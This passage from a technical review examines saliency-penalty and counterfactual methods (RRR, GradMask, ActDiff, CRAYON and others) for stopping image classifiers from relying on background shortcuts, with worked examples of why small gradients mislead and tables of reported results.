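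Segmentation has become much easier since 2021. SAM3, a recent version of SAM, missed the dog in fewer than 0.1% of the Spawrious images. It works less well on parts of objects and unusual subjects. Yazdan Parast and colleagues struggled to get hair masks from an earlier model, especially when the person was bald or wore a hat.

For subjects that such models don't know, a small amount of manual work may be enough. Roder and Schweighofer had one person mark 287 Waterbirds images on a coarse grid, which took a little over four hours, or about 50 seconds per image. A small network trained on these marks then separated the bird from the background in the other images. Marks that included too much background hardly affected the result, but marks that missed parts of the bird sharply lowered worst-group accuracy.

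No infill was best everywhere, and Chang and colleagues recommend trying them all. Choosing an infill by validation accuracy, like choosing a penalty weight that way, works only if the shortcut fails in the validation data. The best of a dozen variants, each averaged over three runs, will also probably look somewhat better than it is.

A mask of the object cannot help with a shortcut inside the object. If most waterbirds in the training data were white, the factual images would still pair white feathers with the label, and the counterfactual images would remove the feathers and the bird's shape together, so neither would teach the model to prefer shape to colour. Chang and colleagues propose making different images for such cases. If the colour blue predicts a class, a counterfactual image could be blue but contain no object, and a factual image could show the object in a random colour. But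 someone would first have to discover that colour is the shortcut, whereas a mask of the object works against any background shortcut, even one nobody has noticed.

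## Why a small gradient does not show that a region is unused

CIDG replaces whole backgrounds, whereas RRR's penalty measures only the effect of very small changes. A model can therefore rely on the background even when its gradient there is almost zero. This can happen in several ways, most of which have at least a partial remedy.

### Saturation

Let $b$ describe the background of a bird photograph, from 1 for all water to −1 for all land. Suppose a model's waterbird logit minus its landbird logit is

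$$4\tanh(5b),$$

where tanh is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and 1. The background alone decides this model's prediction. The model is an illustration, not a trained network.

For a waterbird on water, $b$ is 1 and the probability of "waterbird" is 0.982. The derivative of the logit difference is $20/\cosh^2(5)$, or about 0.004. Yet replacing the water with land lowers the probability to 0.018.

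RRR's penalty is only 0.012 here. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is $1-2p$ times the gradient of the logit difference, or about −0.0035, and the penalty is the square of this value times the usual weight of 1,000. The cross-entropy for the same image is 0.018, so the two terms are similar in size, as Ross and colleagues recommend. A model with the logit difference $4b$ makes practically the same predictions at $b=1$ and $b=-1$, but its penalty is about 14,900. Training can therefore make the penalty a million times smaller without changing the model's answer for any photograph that shows only water or only land.

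Ross and colleagues argue that input gradients, although weak far from the decision boundary, are what is needed to constrain the boundary itself. This works if some training images lie near the boundary. For an image of a shoreline with slightly more water than land ($b = 0.1$), the penalty on the tanh model would be about 131,000. But if every training photograph shows only water or only land, no image triggers this large penalty.

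Another reply is that training may never reach such a model. Suppose the logit difference is $4\tanh(kb)$, where $k$ sets the steepness. At $b=1$, RRR's penalty is largest when $k$ is about 0.9 and decreases on either side. The penalty therefore pushes a smaller $k$ towards zero, as intended, but pushes a larger $k$ higher, which makes the response to the background more abrupt. This suggests that RRR is more likely to work when applied from the start of training than when used to repair a model that already relies on a shortcut.

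The remaining option is to use a saliency map that does not saturate, such as integrated gradients, which gives the water a score of almost exactly 4 with a baseline of $b=0$.

### Moving the gradient to another logit

A penalty on the target logit alone, as in GradMask, can miss a model that responds to water through its landbird logit, though it still detects that response on images of landbirds. It misses a slightly different model on images of both kinds of bird. Suppose the waterbird logit is $\min(0, 2b)$ and the landbird logit is $\min(0, -2b)$. Their difference is always $2b$, so the background again decides the class. The table gives the size of each gradient with respect to $b$.

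| Image | Waterbird logit | Landbird logit | Probability of true class | Target-logit gradient | RRR's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0 | −2 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Landbird on land | −2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Waterbird on land | −2 | 0 | 0.12 | 2 | 1.52 |
| Landbird on water | 0 | −2 | 0.12 | 2 | 1.52 |

When the background agrees with the label, the target logit's gradient with respect to the background is zero, and only the other logit responds to the background. A penalty on the target logit's gradient in the background is therefore zero for both kinds of bird. RRR penalizes the gradient of the summed log probabilities, which depend on both logits, so its penalty is nonzero on every image.

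This is a case of a general result. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) point out in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* that adding the same function of the input to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, but changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of the added function, which can be anything. In the example, adding $\min(0,-2b)$ to the logits $2b$ and 0 produces the model in the table.

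Training images in which background and label disagree make it harder for a model to use the background while keeping its gradient there small. Each one has a target-logit gradient of 2 and a cross-entropy of 2.13, so both terms of the loss penalize the shortcut. Versions of Waterbirds without such images lack this penalty.

Ordinary training does not reward a network for adding such a function, but a saliency penalty can. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a penalty on the target-logit gradient at every pixel. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 76.6%, but the gradients became more informative. They were better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding pixels that the ordinary network could do without. The penalty covered the whole image, so the network could not satisfy it by moving its gradients from one region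 to another. Srinivas and Fleuret did not test a penalty on marked regions.

With two classes, penalising the gradient of the difference between the logits avoids this problem. In the example, that gradient is 2 on every image. *GradMask* includes a "contrast" version that does this, on the reasoning that anything that affects both classes equally is not overfitting. In the paper's experiments, averaged over 20 seeds, this version raised the test AUC on liver scans (0.809 to 0.836), pancreas scans (0.776 to 0.783) and heart scans (0.864 to 0.877), but lowered it on brain scans (0.826 to 0.798). The experiments compare it only with ordinary training, so they do not show whether it does better than penalising a single logit.

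RRR sums log probabilities over the classes, so with three or more classes its gradient can be zero for a feature that the model uses. Suppose a model gives the true class a probability of 0.8 and two other classes 0.1 each. Raising some background feature by one unit adds 4 to the logit of one wrong class and subtracts 4 from the logit of the other. These effects cancel in the summed log probabilities, so RRR's gradient for that feature is zero. But the one-unit increase would raise the first wrong class's probability to 0.87.

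### The penalty acts only at the training images

A saliency penalty constrains the model at the training images and leaves it free everywhere else. Two ReLU units are enough to exploit this. Let the logit difference be

$$4 - 8\max(0,\ 0.5-b) + 8\max(0,\ -0.5-b).$$

This function is 4 on water and −4 on land, as in the tanh example, but its gradient is exactly zero on both, so raising the penalty weight $\lambda_1$ changes nothing. Weight decay does help, because a network needs large weights to change its output so abruptly between the training images.

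Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) demonstrate the problem in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* with points in a plane whose vertical coordinate is irrelevant. They trained a three-layer network with a penalty on the vertical gradient. The decision boundary was nearly vertical close to the training points but curved between them, so changing the irrelevant coordinate could still change the predicted class. Strong weight decay straightened the boundary.

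They also analyse Gaussian process regression, which fits smooth functions whose typical length scale controls how quickly they can vary. Even when the derivative with respect to an irrelevant feature is fixed at zero at every training point, the output still changes with that feature, in proportion to the average of one over the squared length scale. Only a very smooth function is therefore insensitive to the feature everywhere. This result describes how the change scales and does not guarantee a change for every dataset. If all the labels are zero, for example, the fitted function is flat however short the length scale. A similar analysis of two-layer ReLU networks shows that the possible change grows with the distance moved and the sum of the squared weights.

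To avoid the need for heavy smoothing, Heo and colleagues train the model on inputs whose irrelevant features have changed by up to some amount $\kappa$:

$$L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y,\hat y(x)\bigr) + \gamma\max_{|\epsilon_d|\le\kappa} L_{\text{CE}}\bigl(y,\ \hat y(x+(1-m)\odot\epsilon)\bigr).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the change to the input, and $\gamma$ weights the second term, the loss under the worst allowed change. In the tanh example, $\kappa = 0.5$ is too small to help, because the worst change raises the loss on a water image only from 0.018 to 0.019. With $\kappa = 2$, the change can turn water into land, and the worst loss is 4.02. CIDG also changes the background a lot in its factual images, but it uses a particular replacement instead of searching for the worst one.

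Heo and colleagues approximate the maximum in three ways. Avg-Ex averages the loss over random noise. PGD-Ex takes seven gradient steps towards a harmful change, and may miss the most harmful one. IBP-Ex calculates a range that covers each unit's values under all allowed changes, then trains on the lowest possible logit for the true class and the highest for the others. Heo and colleagues recommend IBP-Ex only for small networks.

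They compared these methods on three datasets with known shortcuts. In their version of Decoy MNIST, half of each image is a simple coloured pattern that reveals the label, and the digit and pattern swap places at random. The other datasets show plant leaves, where the background is the shortcut, and skin lesions, where about half the benign images contain a coloured patch. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, averaged over three runs. Each class is a group for the digits and leaves, but the lesion groups also depend on whether the image contains a patch. Training time was measured on the skin lesions and is given relative to ordinary training.

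| Training | Decoy MNIST | Leaves | Skin lesions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| RRR-style gradient penalty | 46.2% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
| Avg-Ex | 19.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | |
| PGD-Ex | 51.4% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| IBP-Ex | 47.6% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| PGD-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.8% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
| IBP-Ex and gradient penalty | 95.0% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

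On the skin lesions, PGD-Ex and IBP-Ex lead the gradient penalty by less than the penalty's standard deviation of 7.4 points. On Decoy MNIST, the validation images had misleading patterns like those in the test images, which made it easier to choose good settings. The gradient penalty's exact score on Decoy MNIST is also in doubt. An appendix lists 28.1% on the worst digit at its best setting, but the average accuracy and standard deviations listed with it match those for Group DRO in the main results, so one of the tables may contain a copying error. The penalty's scores in both tables are far below the combined methods' 95%.

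The networks trained on Decoy MNIST give the clearest example of why a model should not be judged by the size of its gradient. For a typical training image, the gradient over the irrelevant half had a length of 0.0023 with the gradient penalty and 6.7 with IBP-Ex, almost 3,000 times as large. Yet the two networks were about equally accurate. The penalised network's gradients over the digit had also shrunk. Its gradient over the irrelevant half was 0.26 times as large as its gradient over the digit, compared with 0.05 times for IBP-Ex.

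Using integrated gradients to correct the attribution map for saturation was not enough to make the training work. Penalizing integrated gradients gave an average accuracy of 26.7% on Decoy MNIST, compared with 72.5% for penalizing plain gradients.

The leaf experiment tests locality more directly. When Heo and colleagues added weak noise to the background, worst-group accuracy was 66.1% with the gradient penalty alone and 67.2% with both the penalty and PGD-Ex. With noise 30 times as strong, the figures were 34.8% and 50.8%. The gradient penalty alone protected the model about as well as the combination against small changes, but less well against large ones.

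Perturbation training also becomes less effective as the number of irrelevant features grows. Heo and colleagues consider a linear regression in which $D$ irrelevant features each equal the label and one relevant feature equals the label plus noise of variance $1/K$. Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, but the noise largely cancels when the model averages over many of them. The relevant feature gets a weight of $K/(D+K)$. If $K$ is 10, this is 0.5 with 10 irrelevant features and 0.01 with 990. Heo and colleagues give this as their reason for adding a gradient penalty, and it is consistent with the large gain on Decoy MNIST, where half of all pixels reveal the label.

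Robustness to bounded changes does not guarantee that a model ignores the shortcut either. PGD-Ex's accuracy on benign skin images with a patch fell from 99.0% to 62.2% when Heo and colleagues painted over the patch with the image's mean colour. IBP-Ex's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 81.6%. The standard deviations across runs were about 17 points once the patch was covered, but the average drops show that both models still relied on it.

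*Exploring Counterfactual Alignment Loss towards Human-centered AI* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) also uses large changes. Its method searches for a sparse change to the image that switches the prediction, then penalises the part of that change outside the marked region. In the tanh example, the search would have to move $b$ from 1 to below 0, so the loss would penalise this background change even though the gradient there is almost zero. But the penalty depends on the size of the change. If the decision boundary moved to $b = 0.9$, a much smaller change would switch the prediction, so the penalty would fall even though the model had become more sensitive to the background.

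### What a mask cannot express

All these methods rely on a mask, which cannot mark a shortcut that has no position of its own, such as lighting. GradMask mentions in its introduction that hospitals use different scanner settings, which alter the signal in medical images. Suppose one hospital's scanner makes every pixel brighter. A model could recognise that hospital from the average brightness *inside* the tumour outline. The model's gradient outside the outline would be exactly zero, and replacing everything outside would not change its output.

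The skin lesion images contain a similar case. Masks cover the coloured patches, but Heo and colleagues note that the images with patches also show the lesion at a consistently smaller scale. A model could use the scale to recognise these images as benign without using the patches.

A saliency penalty can work without a mask. Hesse and colleagues cite earlier penalties that make models rely more on shape or less on fine-grained noise. These target a property of the image or the saliency map instead of a position, but someone still has to identify the problem first, as with CIDG's edits for a colour shortcut.

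A mask also assigns 0 to everything outside the marked region, whether it is a shortcut or useful context. Liu and colleagues study lung nodule diagnosis, with nodules marked by doctors. In their example, an ordinary network relied mainly on the background, including the ribs and spine. They acknowledge that such features might make a network more accurate than a person, and that penalizing them more strongly could lower accuracy. But they prefer features that radiologists can understand, and warn that the others may reflect spurious correlations.

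### Large gradients in regions the model does not use

The gradient can also be large in regions the model does not use. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested the common assumption that features with larger gradients matter more for the prediction. They ranked the pixels of each image by gradient and made two datasets, one with only the highest-ranked pixels and one with only the lowest-ranked. They trained a new network on each and compared the accuracies.

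If the assumption holds, the highest-ranked pixels should give better accuracy than the lowest-ranked ones. They did for a small network on photographs of house numbers, but on pictures of clothes the ranking was no better than a random one. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the lowest-ranked pixels gave better accuracy whenever the datasets kept less than 40% of the pixels.

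This test shows how much information the pixels give a new network, but the original network may have used different information. Shah and colleagues therefore built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which the informative region is known. Each image contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a pattern that is the same for both classes, placed one above the other in random order. Networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions. Yet their gradients highlighted both the pattern and the digit.

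When Shah and colleagues always put the digit on top, the gradients highlighted only the digit. They conclude that the gradient for one image also highlights places where the evidence appears in other images, and call this feature leakage. They prove that it can occur in a simplified setting, where each input has the evidence in one of several possible blocks and the blocks that never contain it hold only noise. In this setting, a wide network that separates the classes by the largest possible margin can have a gradient that is equally large in every block that could contain the evidence and zero in the rest.

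The gradient can be large even where the input contains no evidence. Ross and colleagues saw examples of this and counted it as an advantage. On handwritten digits, the gradient sometimes highlighted empty areas where an extra line would turn one digit into another. On text, it highlighted words that were not in the document but would have changed the prediction if added.

RRR's penalty can therefore be large for a sound model. Birds appear in different parts of different photographs, so a network that detects feathers anywhere in the image may have a gradient over the lake, because feathers there would change its output. The penalty discourages this useful response along with the shortcut. To avoid the penalty, the network has to suppress its response to small changes away from the bird. Networks can learn to do this. When Shah and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial changes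 to the whole image, the gradients on BlockMNIST fell only on the digit.

### What a zero gradient does establish

A zero background gradient at one image shows that sufficiently small changes to that background have a negligible effect on the penalised output. For larger changes, the conclusion depends on how quickly the gradient can vary. If the gradient with respect to $b$ is zero at one image and never changes by more than $M$ per unit of $b$, then changing $b$ by $\delta$ changes the output by at most

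$$\tfrac{1}{2}M\delta^2.$$

Replacing water with land means $\delta = 2$. If $M$ is 0.5, the logit difference can change by at most 1, so a waterbird with a logit difference of 4 keeps a probability of at least 0.95. In the tanh example, $M$ is about 77 and the limit is 154, which is too large to be useful. If the gradient is zero at every point on a path from one background to another, both backgrounds give the same output, however complicated the model is elsewhere.

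A gradient penalty should therefore work best on a smooth model whose training images cover the values between one form of the shortcut and another. It should also work best when it acts on an output that determines the prediction, such as the difference between two logits, and when the shortcut lies entirely outside the marked region. The original Decoy MNIST experiment comes close to these conditions. It uses a small network, exact masks and squares in ten evenly spaced shades, so the training images are spread across the range. Heo and colleagues report that existing methods all did equally well on an earlier version of Decoy MNIST, so they made a harder one where the shortcut fills half the image.

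## Tests on image classifiers

A saliency penalty can fail in two ways. Training may not move the saliency map onto the marked region, or the map may move without making the model more accurate on shifted data. Accuracy alone doesn't show which failure occurred, but several papers also measure whether the map moved.

### Scoring a map against the marks

Chang and colleagues treat each pixel's saliency as a prediction of whether the pixel belongs to the foreground, and check it against the relevance mask. They lower a threshold from the highest saliency to the lowest, selecting more pixels as it falls. Precision is the share of selected pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the share of the object's pixels that are selected. The map's score is the area under the precision-recall curve, given here out of 100.

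Suppose a bird covers two of an image's ten pixels, and these rank first and fourth in saliency. Precision is 1/1 when the threshold reaches the first bird pixel and 2/4 when it reaches the second, so the score is about 75. In a large photograph with the same proportions, a random map would have a precision of about 20% at every threshold, because the bird covers a fifth of the pixels. The chance level is therefore the foreground's share of the image. Animals in camera-trap photographs are often small, so scores below 10 there are not directly comparable with scores near 60 on ImageNet-9.

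Only the order of the pixels matters. If a penalty halved every value in the map, the score would stay the same.

The penalty acts on the input gradient of the target logit, but Chang and colleagues score maps from DeepLiftShap, which compares a network's response to an image with its response to reference images and divides the difference among the pixels. Because this comparison involves large changes to the input, it can detect some effects that saturation hides from the gradient. A better DeepLiftShap score is therefore stronger evidence than a smaller gradient, which the penalty produces directly. Chang and colleagues also scored input gradients and found that the methods ranked similarly.

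### Does the penalty move the map?

The table gives map scores and accuracy on the hardest shifted test set for each dataset. The paper's main accuracy results use the moderate penalty, which has a weight of 0.0001 on ImageNet-9, 10 on Waterbirds and 100 on Camera Traps. The strong penalty has weights of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 respectively.

| Training | ImageNet-9, Mixed-Next: map | Accuracy | Waterbirds, flipped: map | Accuracy | Camera Traps, new locations: map | AUC |
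|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.2 | 47.5 | 48.8 | 76.1 | 7.2 | 70.2 |
| Moderate penalty | 58.8 | 48.5 | 55.0 | 77.6 | 7.5 | 72.2 |
| Strong penalty | 61.2 | 45.9 | 57.7 | 72.4 | 7.6 | 69.4 |
| Counterfactual images | 58.7 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 7.8 | 70.4 |
| Factual images | 61.6 | 53.3 | 50.6 | 80.7 | 9.3 | 70.8 |
| Both kinds and the penalty | 61.2 | 55.5 | 50.2 | 90.6 | | |

The moderate penalty clearly changed the map on Waterbirds, but on the other two datasets the change was about as large as the standard deviation between runs. The small change on ImageNet-9 is not surprising because the weight was tiny, and a weight of 100 raised the score by 3 points.

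On Camera Traps, the score reached only 7.6 even with a weight of 10,000 on the gradient constraint. Training on factual images with shuffled backgrounds, without any gradient constraint, gave a score of 9.3, although the standard deviation was 1.8.

### Does accuracy follow?

On Waterbirds, the strong penalty produced the best map score and the lowest accuracy in the table. Counterfactual images raised accuracy by 9.5 points but did not change the map score.

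One possible reason is that Chang and colleagues score only the size of each pixel's saliency, so water looks equally bright whether it counts for or against "waterbird". The counterfactual loss trains the model to label an empty lake "landbird", so the model may still respond strongly to water, but as evidence against "waterbird".

ImageNet-9 allows a closer comparison, because the strong penalty and the factual images produced almost the same map score. Accuracy was 7.4 points higher with the factual images. The strong penalty also lowered accuracy on the unedited test images, from 82.0% to 80.8%, so it may have weakened the model's response to the objects too.

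On all three datasets, the strong penalty gave a better map score but lower average accuracy than the moderate one, so a developer who chose the penalty weight by looking at the maps would have picked the less accurate setting each time. The difference on Camera Traps is uncertain because the strong penalty's AUC there had a standard deviation of 7.8.

Chang and colleagues also plotted map score against accuracy for all the models they trained. $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit accounts for, was 0.4 on Mixed-Next, 0.16 at new camera locations and 0.08 on flipped Waterbirds. The relationship was weaker where the shortcut still worked, with an $R^2$ of 0.07 at familiar camera locations and 0.004 on the usual Waterbirds backgrounds.

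Even the figure of 0.4 does not show that moving the map improved accuracy, because each plot mixes several training methods. For example, factual images give a model more examples of the objects, which could improve both its accuracy and its map independently.

The penalty helped in some cases. On Camera Traps, adding it to counterfactual images with tiled gaps raised the map score from 7.8 to 8.8 and the AUC from 70.4 to 74.0. Adding it to factual images raised the map score from 9.3 to 9.7 and the AUC from 70.8 to 73.2. The map score and accuracy improved together, as they did with the moderate penalty on Waterbirds.

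### ActDiff and the crosses

In *Underwhelming Generalization Improvements From Controlling Feature Attribution* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues had already reported a weak link between saliency maps and accuracy. They later added more methods and data and retitled the paper *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*.

Their own method, ActDiff, constrains the network's internal activations instead of its saliency map. For each image $x$, it makes a copy $\tilde x$ in which the pixels outside the marked region are in random order. The penalty is

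$$L_{\text{act}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{l=1}^{n}\bigl\lVert o_l(\tilde x) - o_l(x)\bigr\rVert_2,$$

where $o_l$ is the output of layer $l$, before its activation function, in a network with $n$ layers. If scrambling the background leaves every layer's output unchanged, the penalty is zero. The scrambled copy resembles one of CIDG's factual images with shuffled pixels. But CIDG trains the model to give the copy the right label, while ActDiff trains it to process the copy in the same way as the original. ActDiff applies the classification loss only to the original.

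Viviano and colleagues first tested ActDiff on artificial images labelled by whether they contain one cross or two. The masks cover the crosses. In the 500 training images, a small square appears in the bottom left corner if there is one cross and in the bottom right if there are two. In the validation and test images, the corners are swapped, so a model that relies entirely on the square has an AUC of 0.

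The table shows results for an 18-layer ResNet at the end of training, averaged over ten runs. Masked training means training the network only on images with everything outside the mask obscured, then testing it on full images.

| Training | AUC, training images | AUC, validation images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Masked training | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| GradMask | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| ActDiff | 1.00 | 1.00 |
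| ActDiff and GradMask | 0.53 | 0.52 |

ActDiff solved the problem completely. Masked training helped less, probably because the network had never seen a square and so had not learned to ignore one. With GradMask, the network hardly learned the training images. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the gradient is never exactly zero anywhere, so the penalty constantly adds noise to training.

Every penalty had a fixed weight of 10, so this is not a fair test of GradMask at its best. ActDiff also failed on a simpler convolutional network, with an AUC of 0.50 on both sets. When Viviano and colleagues tuned the settings for the revised paper, saliency penalties were still generally more sensitive to them than the other methods were.

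### Medical scans and X-rays

The 2019 paper also tests the methods on three sets of medical scans, where the task is to detect the liver, the pancreas or the heart's left atrium. The masks are blurred outlines of the organ. Each training set has only 128 images. The table gives the ResNet's average test AUC.

| Training | Liver | Left atrium | Pancreas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
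| Masked training | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
| GradMask | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| ActDiff | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| ActDiff and GradMask | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.84 |

On the liver and heart scans, ActDiff's saliency maps focused on the correct organ, but its AUC was no better than ordinary training's. GradMask's maps focused on the correct organ less consistently, yet its AUC was 0.03 higher on both sets of scans. Viviano and colleagues suggest that saliency penalties may improve accuracy by adding useful noise to training, regardless of how they affect the maps. The test scans come from the same collections as the training scans, so these results provide little evidence about shortcuts.

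To test models under a shifted distribution, Viviano and colleagues combined chest X-rays from two collections, PadChest and NIH ChestX-ray8. The task was to detect emphysema, a lung disease. In the training set of 998 images, 90% of the unhealthy patients came from PadChest and 10% from NIH. The validation and test sets reversed these proportions. The average images from the two collections differ visibly at the edges, far from the lungs, so they used a circular mask that marks the edges as irrelevant.

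The ResNet's test AUC was 0.70 without the link between collection and disease, but fell to 0.44, worse than chance, when the link was present. ActDiff and GradMask both improved on 0.44, but only ActDiff did better than chance.

GradMask's maps had more saliency on the lungs, while ActDiff's highlighted bright areas outside them. A doctor judging by the maps would have chosen GradMask, the model that did worse than guessing. On the liver and heart scans, ActDiff had the better maps but GradMask had the better AUC, so neither method was better on both measures.

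Viviano and colleagues also blanked out everything outside the circle in every image, in both training and testing. The resulting model did about as well as the one trained with ActDiff. They conclude that the difference between the collections probably affects almost every pixel, in which case no mask could separate it from the signs of disease.

### RRR in the revised paper

The revised paper adds RRR and an adversarial method that, like ActDiff, is meant to make the network's representations insensitive to the irrelevant region. It also adds a pneumonia dataset from the RSNA, a radiology society, in which the X-ray view is linked to the disease.

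Viviano and colleagues chose each method's penalty weight using validation data that differed from the training data. For RRR, they chose 0.0001 on both X-ray datasets that contained a shortcut. This was apparently the smallest weight they allowed, so the search almost removed the penalty.

In an appendix, Viviano and colleagues tested the case where the validation data contained the shortcut at the same strength as the training data. They could not use such data to choose a good penalty weight, so they set every weight to 1. In the test data, the link between shortcut and disease was reversed. The results are AUCs averaged over five runs.

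| Training | Hospital X-rays: validation | Test | Pneumonia: validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Masked training | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| GradMask | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| RRR | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.36 |

GradMask helped on the hospital X-rays but not on the pneumonia data, and RRR did not help on either. Masked training did best on both, although its AUC of 0.43 on the pneumonia data is worse than guessing. Masked training also needs no penalty weight, which helps when developers have no shifted data for tuning one. Viviano and colleagues recommend taking validation data from a different environment, such as another hospital. Developers don't need to know what the shortcut is, as long as it is likely to differ there.

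ActDiff can hurt performance when there is no shortcut to remove. It lowered the AUC from 0.93 to 0.63 on the hospital X-rays without a shortcut, and from 0.76 to 0.60 on the corresponding pneumonia data. Reducing its weight to $10^{-16}$ restored ordinary performance on the hospital X-rays, but a similarly tiny weight did not restore it on the pneumonia data.

With the shortcut present, ActDiff raised the AUC on the pneumonia data from 0.20 to 0.68. A second search raised it to 0.71 with a penalty weight of about $10^{-12}$, which should leave the loss practically unchanged. Viviano and colleagues suspect that the small masks make the penalty unusually strong. But the gain may also come partly from the learning rate, which was almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training, rather than from the masks.

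In the appendix, Viviano and colleagues also report a simple test of whether saliency maps can reveal which predictions will fail. They averaged the maps for correct and incorrect predictions separately. The two averages were obviously different for the crosses but not clearly different for the X-rays.

### Training on yes-or-no judgements

CRAYON, by Lee and colleagues, starts from a trained model and uses people's judgements of its Grad-CAM maps. Two people see each training image with its map and answer a question such as "Is the strong highlight mainly on the bird?" The map counts as relevant if both say yes and irrelevant if both say no. If they disagree, the method does not use the map. Lee and colleagues collected judgements for maps and neurons from 5,893 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

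Let $M$ be the original map and $M'$ the map of the model during further training, each divided by its largest value. The added loss for one image is

$$\sum_d M'_d\,(1-M_d)\ \text{ if } M \text{ is relevant}, \qquad \sum_d M'_d\,M_d\ \text{ if } M \text{ is irrelevant}.$$

A "yes" therefore keeps the map where it was, and a "no" pushes it away from the areas it used to highlight.

However, a "no" does not identify the right area. Suppose a map of a four-cell image has values of 1 and 0.8 on two cells of water, 0.2 on the bird and 0 on the sky, and people judge it irrelevant. A new map that highlights only the bird has a loss of 0.2, while one that highlights only the sky has a loss of 0. Minimizing this loss alone would favor the sky, so the model has to learn from the labels and the other images that the bird is more useful.

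An ablation on Waterbirds is consistent with this weakness. Worst-group accuracy was 22.5% after further ordinary training, 46.6% with only the irrelevant maps, 67.4% with only the relevant maps, and 72.3% with both. Most of the gain came from images for which the model already had a good map. However, the relevant maps had a much larger weight in the loss, so the comparison does not show which kind of judgement is more informative.

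A second version, CRAYON-Pruning, uses human judgments about neurons in the network's second-to-last layer. People look at the image patches that activate a neuron most strongly and judge whether the patches show something relevant. The method removes neurons whose patches are mostly irrelevant, then retrains the last layer. On Waterbirds, it removed 1,034 of 2,048 neurons.

Lee and colleagues compared both versions of CRAYON with RRR, GradMask, ActDiff, GRADIA and Rao and colleagues' training with bounding boxes. All of these other methods used exact maps, or boxes derived from those maps, instead of hand-drawn marks. This should have given these methods an advantage over CRAYON.

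The table gives averages over five runs. Waterbirds and the smile task use worst-group accuracy. In the smile task's training images, most people with black hair are smiling and most people with blond hair are not. The last column is accuracy on ImageNet-9's Mixed-Rand test set.

| Training | Waterbirds | Smiles | Mixed-Rand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4% | 32.6% | 78.3% |
| RRR | 54.0% | 42.2% | 80.1% |
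| GradMask | 58.4% | 8.4% | 80.1% |
| ActDiff | 64.6% | 41.3% | 75.8% |
| GRADIA | 60.9% | 41.8% | 79.8% |
| Bounding boxes | 66.4% | 33.3% | 80.8% |
| CRAYON, maps | 72.3% | 83.3% | 80.9% |
| CRAYON, neurons | 69.0% | 69.5% | 78.6% |
| CRAYON, both | 76.0% | 84.4% | 81.7% |

RRR improved on the original model in all three tests. Its gain on Waterbirds was large, but the original model had a lot of room to improve because it relied heavily on the background. The gap between RRR and GradMask on Waterbirds was only slightly larger than the standard deviation of either.

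CRAYON's advantage over the other methods is smaller than it appears from the worst-group figures, except on the smile task. On Mixed-Rand, the map version is practically tied with training on bounding boxes. On Waterbirds, training on boxes gave a slightly higher average accuracy across the four groups, 85.9% against 85.2%. Lee and colleagues' claim that the map version beats every method with more complex annotations therefore doesn't hold on every measure they report.

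On the smile task, Lee and colleagues automatically generated the other methods' masks, which covered the eyes and mouth. They attribute these methods' poor results to the mismatch between binary masks and maps with continuous values. They say GradMask did especially badly because its masking changes the rest of the face. But GradMask does not edit the image, so the penalty more likely weakened the network's response to useful parts of the face. CRAYON's annotators also had more freedom, because they said whether they could recognise a smile from the highlighted area, wherever it was.

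CRAYON needs few judgements. Its map version reached a worst-group accuracy of 69.7% with about 500 annotated Waterbirds images. The same judgements raised the worst-group accuracy of ConvNeXt, a newer network, from 66.2% to 76.7%. Even without guidance, ConvNeXt was more accurate on the worst group than the ResNet-50 trained with RRR, so the choice of network can matter as much as the penalty.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

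Ghitu and colleagues compared RRR with their own extension, R4. R4 aims to penalise the largest irrelevant gradient that any change of limited size to the irrelevant features could produce:

$$\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\epsilon}\ \bigl\lVert (1-m)\odot\nabla_x f\bigl(x+(1-m)\odot\xi\bigr)\bigr\rVert.$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $\xi$ is the change and $\epsilon$ is its largest allowed size. This addresses models whose gradient is small at the training images and large between them.

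Computing the exact maximum is impractical, so Rand-R4 samples random changes, Adv-R4 searches for one that gives a large value, and Cert-R4 calculates an upper limit. As printed, though, all three formulas measure how far the gradient departs from its value at the training image. That difference would be zero for a model that responds to the background at a constant rate, even if it responds strongly.

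The table gives worst-group accuracy. "Decoy skin" is a set of skin images with an artificial shortcut like the one in Decoy MNIST. "Smoothed RRR" averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image.

| Training | Decoy MNIST | Decoy skin | Skin lesions | Leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 22.4% | 48.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| RRR | 85.4% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Smoothed RRR | 85.3% | 70.8% | 64.6% | 61.9% |
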